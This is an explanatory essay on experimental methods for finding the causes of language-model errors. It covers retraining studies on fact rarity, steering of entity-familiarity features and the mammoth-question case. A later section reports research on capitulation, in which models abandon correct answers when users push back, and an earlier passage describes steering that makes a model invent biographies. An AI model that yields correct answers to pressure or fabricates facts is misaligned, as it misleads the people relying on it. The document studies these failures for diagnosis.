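Editing a prompt can't change how rare an entity was in the training text. Replacing an obscure town with a famous one introduces a different town, with its own name, history and sources. Stating the fact in the prompt only makes its rarity matter less. To vary rarity itself, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model.

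Without retraining, the evidence is correlational. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether OLMo, an open model, recalls it, but frequent facts may also be simpler or better explained. Hu and colleagues measured fame partly by Wikipedia page views and found fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. This is evidence against a simple preference for famous names, but they did not measure how often each fact appeared in training.

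In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) combined a correlation with an early retraining experiment. They counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 25% on questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

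They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. Before training a second model, they sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that matched those questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

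This supports a causal link, but the intervention deleted about 30% of the training text, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. To allow for this, Kandpal and colleagues examined only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. They needed to compare the drop with the drop on questions whose documents remained. The deletion was also larger than the natural difference between common and rare facts, since it reduced the number of matching documents to zero.

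Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 from early in training, altered the next batch of text and continued training for 150 or 500 steps. They targeted facts that the model had first learned during that stretch. For each fact, they replaced documents that mention both the subject and the answer with unrelated documents, changing 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch.

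Accuracy fell on the target facts but hardly changed on all the other facts, which served as a control, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run five times because even identical training runs gave different results. They compared the altered runs with reruns on the original text, rather than with the original model, because they had selected facts that the original model got right, and a rerun would get some of those wrong by chance.

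Even without the matching documents, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity brought accuracy down to that baseline, but it changed 17% to 44% of the batch. Documents that mention a fact's subject and answer together therefore help the model learn it, but they are not the only source. The model may also have learned from earlier text or by linking several documents. The experiment covers only a short stretch of early training, so it doesn't show how many of a finished model's errors come from rarity.

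Rarity can combine several properties, including how few mentions an entity has and how little those mentions vary. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), repeating the same statement could teach Qwen3-4B to recite a new fact but not necessarily to use it in other kinds of question. Eight times as many training steps did not help, but training on 24 different prompts about the fact narrowed the gap. Common entities may therefore be easier partly because people write about them in more varied ways, and an experiment that only duplicated documents could miss this.

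Comparing two interventions also requires checking that they are equally large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) studied verbs that prefer one sentence pattern over another. Tripling the frequency of the usual pattern in GPT-2's additional training raised the model's score for avoiding the unusual one by 0.73, while tripling the unusual pattern lowered the score by only 0.29. The researchers take this difference as evidence for their theory that established patterns block their alternatives. However, tripling a common pattern may add far more sentences than tripling a rare one, so the two changes may not have been equally large.

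*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) avoids all-or-nothing comparisons by dividing book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 and showing them to the models between 1 and 128 times. The researcher in the running example could adapt this by inventing several hundred towns, each with a founding date and a founder, and randomly assigning each town to appear in few or many varied documents. After training, the model would answer a date question and a person question about every town. If rarity causes the gap, errors should depend on the number of documents and not on the question type.

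### Changing a signal of familiarity

Retraining is expensive, and it doesn't show what happens inside the model when rarity leads to a wrong answer. The model may have an internal signal for whether it recognises an entity. Researchers can change this signal without changing the prompt's wording or the training text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, called it unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each SAE feature, they calculated

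s = f_known − f_unknown,

where f is the share of entities on which the feature is active. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, and did the same in reverse for unknown entities. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example led it to invent facts about a non-existent player. As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same strength.

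The steering was about twice as large as the model's entire activation at that point, far more than one feature would normally contribute. Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate test that is more informative about ordinary runs. They removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, and the model declined to answer much less often. However, this direction may also carry other kinds of refusal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which audits the same two features, distinguishes declining for lack of knowledge from other refusals and uses a refusal of another kind as its positive control.

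These experiments mostly measured whether the model declined to answer, not whether its answers were right. A model that declines more often can make fewer errors without knowing any more, as with Claude's lower error rate on SimpleQA. When the model doesn't know the answer, the familiarity signal seems to affect whether it answers wrongly or declines.

Anthropic's interpretability team proposed a mechanism of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. A name may be familiar enough to suppress it even when the model lacks the requested fact. If so, wrong answers should be most common for half-familiar entities, because the model would decline to answer about unfamiliar ones.

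In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) form such hypotheses by tracing connections between features in a simplified copy of the model, then test them by changing features in the original. Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", but answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California. They report that the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where it worked. The mechanism may therefore explain some hallucinations without being the usual cause.

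Later studies disagree about how well a familiarity signal can control a model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steered a model towards both "familiar" and "unfamiliar" at a range of strengths, with random directions of equal size as controls. Pushing well-known entities towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing unknown and invented entities towards "familiar" lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model then produced fluent biographies of people it had no information about. The effect grew steadily with steering strength, which is harder to explain as general damage to the model than an effect seen only at one extreme setting.

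In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), steering with a direction that perfectly separated real entities from fake ones had little effect on refusals and made fabrication worse. Turning the direction by 15 degrees towards one that controls refusal raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%. The two studies may have found different directions, only one of which the model uses.

### Controls in the capitulation study

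Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used several controls to study capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked eight models 568 trivia questions and responded with four types of pushback, from simple doubt to emotional appeals. To find a candidate direction, they took questions on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes held firm, and averaged the difference in its activations between the two cases. Comparing responses to the same question keeps question difficulty from confounding the comparison.

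Before ablating a direction, Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether it could distinguish switching an answer from keeping it, using questions that had not been used to compute the direction. The direction had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 and score clearly better than directions computed from shuffled labels. It passed in three of the eight models. They ablated the direction in two of those three and in one model where it had failed.

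| Model | AUROC | Gate | Switched before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B is a negative control. If ablating it had changed behaviour, the method might merely be disturbing the models. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that ablating it had no effect, but the interval for the effect includes a fall of 4.8 points, the full effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The control also comes from a different model, and ablating an unrelated direction in Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been better. The null result in Llama is more informative because its interval excludes a fall of that size.

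The positive control was to find a direction that separates conversations with pushback from those without it, and the method did this perfectly in all eight models. This is much easier than detecting capitulation, because the text of those conversations is visibly different. The control shows that the method can find an obvious direction, but it doesn't test the ablation. A positive control is most useful when its effect is about as hard to detect as the effect being studied.

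Aamir and Bin Adil calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, keeping all the responses to each question together. This grouping prevents the intervals from being too narrow, as does Miller's correction for clusters of related questions.

Their design also shows why it helps to list every difference between the responses being contrasted. Each question received each type of pushback only once, so any two responses to the same question followed different types. The direction could therefore partly represent the wording of the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each type, and these directions were broadly similar. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal, but it may still contribute.

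### The mammoth questions

Sometimes a series of sensible edits still leaves several explanations for an error. In informal tests, GPT-4 said "yes" when asked for a one-word answer on whether any mammoths were still alive in December, which most people would take to mean last December. The newer GPT-5 answered correctly.

GPT-4 correctly answered "no" about Japanese otters, Neanderthals and brachiosauruses, for March as well as December, so general trouble with time or extinct animals doesn't seem to explain its error about mammoths. It also answered correctly about *Myotragus*, a goat-like island animal that died out around 2300 BCE, so a fairly recent extinction isn't enough to produce the error. Removing the one-word limit did not help with mammoths.

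These swaps suggest that the cause is specific to mammoths. One possible cause is the wide news coverage of a mammoth population on Wrangel Island, in the Arctic, that survived thousands of years longer than mammoths elsewhere. Because of this coverage, the training text probably contains many statements that mammoths were "still alive" surprisingly late. When the question was about mainland mammoths, GPT-4 answered "no", as this explanation predicts.

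The word "mainland" changes more than one thing, though. It excludes the Wrangel Island population from the question and makes the phrase less familiar. At least three accounts remain:

- The model repeats a common association between mammoths and "still alive".
- It takes the question to be about some December in the past, and correctly uses what it has learned about Wrangel Island.
- It draws on a different body of text about mammoths, such as reports of plans to bring them back.

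The ambiguous month can't be enough to cause the error, because the same wording caused no error with other species. It could still be necessary, if the error appears only when a question combines an ambiguous month with a popular claim. Swapping the species or the month separately would not reveal this unless the researcher also removed the ambiguity from the mammoth question.

If GPT-4 misreads the month, specifying the year should eliminate the errors, but if it repeats an association, some should remain. Testing the role of news coverage directly would require new training text. For example, a researcher could invent extinct animals and write articles reporting that half of them survived longer than scientists had thought. The other half would get the same number of articles about something else. After training on these articles, the model would answer the December question about all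 the animals.

### The risk of fitting the story to the result

Searching for an intervention that matches the signal may seem guaranteed to succeed, because a researcher who keeps trying interventions will eventually find one that lowers the error rate and can then call whatever it changed the cause.

This objection is serious because if ten interventions have no effect and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Retesting the one that seemed to work on new questions reduces the overall chance of being misled to about 1%, since a useless intervention has only about a 2.5% chance of producing a significant effect in the same direction again. The researcher should still report the other nine interventions.

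Retesting doesn't help when the effect is real but the explanation is wrong. For one of the coding errors that CHIVE investigated, telling the model to copy field names exactly may reduce the errors every time without revealing why they occurred. The procedure therefore selects experiments by how much the candidate explanations' predictions differ, not by how much the experiments lower the error rate. In the running example, switching to a question about the same town with a person as the answer left the error rate almost unchanged. This was informative because only one of the three candidates, rarity, had predicted it.

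Writing predictions down before an experiment makes them harder to reinterpret later. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses before collecting data. One hypothesis, that pushback would spoil correct answers more often than it repaired wrong ones in models of every size, failed because the two rates were about equal in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. An earlier finding of theirs about Llama-3.2-1B also disappeared when they used five wordings for each type of pushback instead of one.

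They now suggest that a direction has to clear the validation gate comfortably before ablating it will change behaviour. Three ablations, each in a different model, are too few to establish this. If it is right, ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.720, should not reduce capitulation. They have not yet run that experiment, and if capitulation does fall, the suggestion will need to change.
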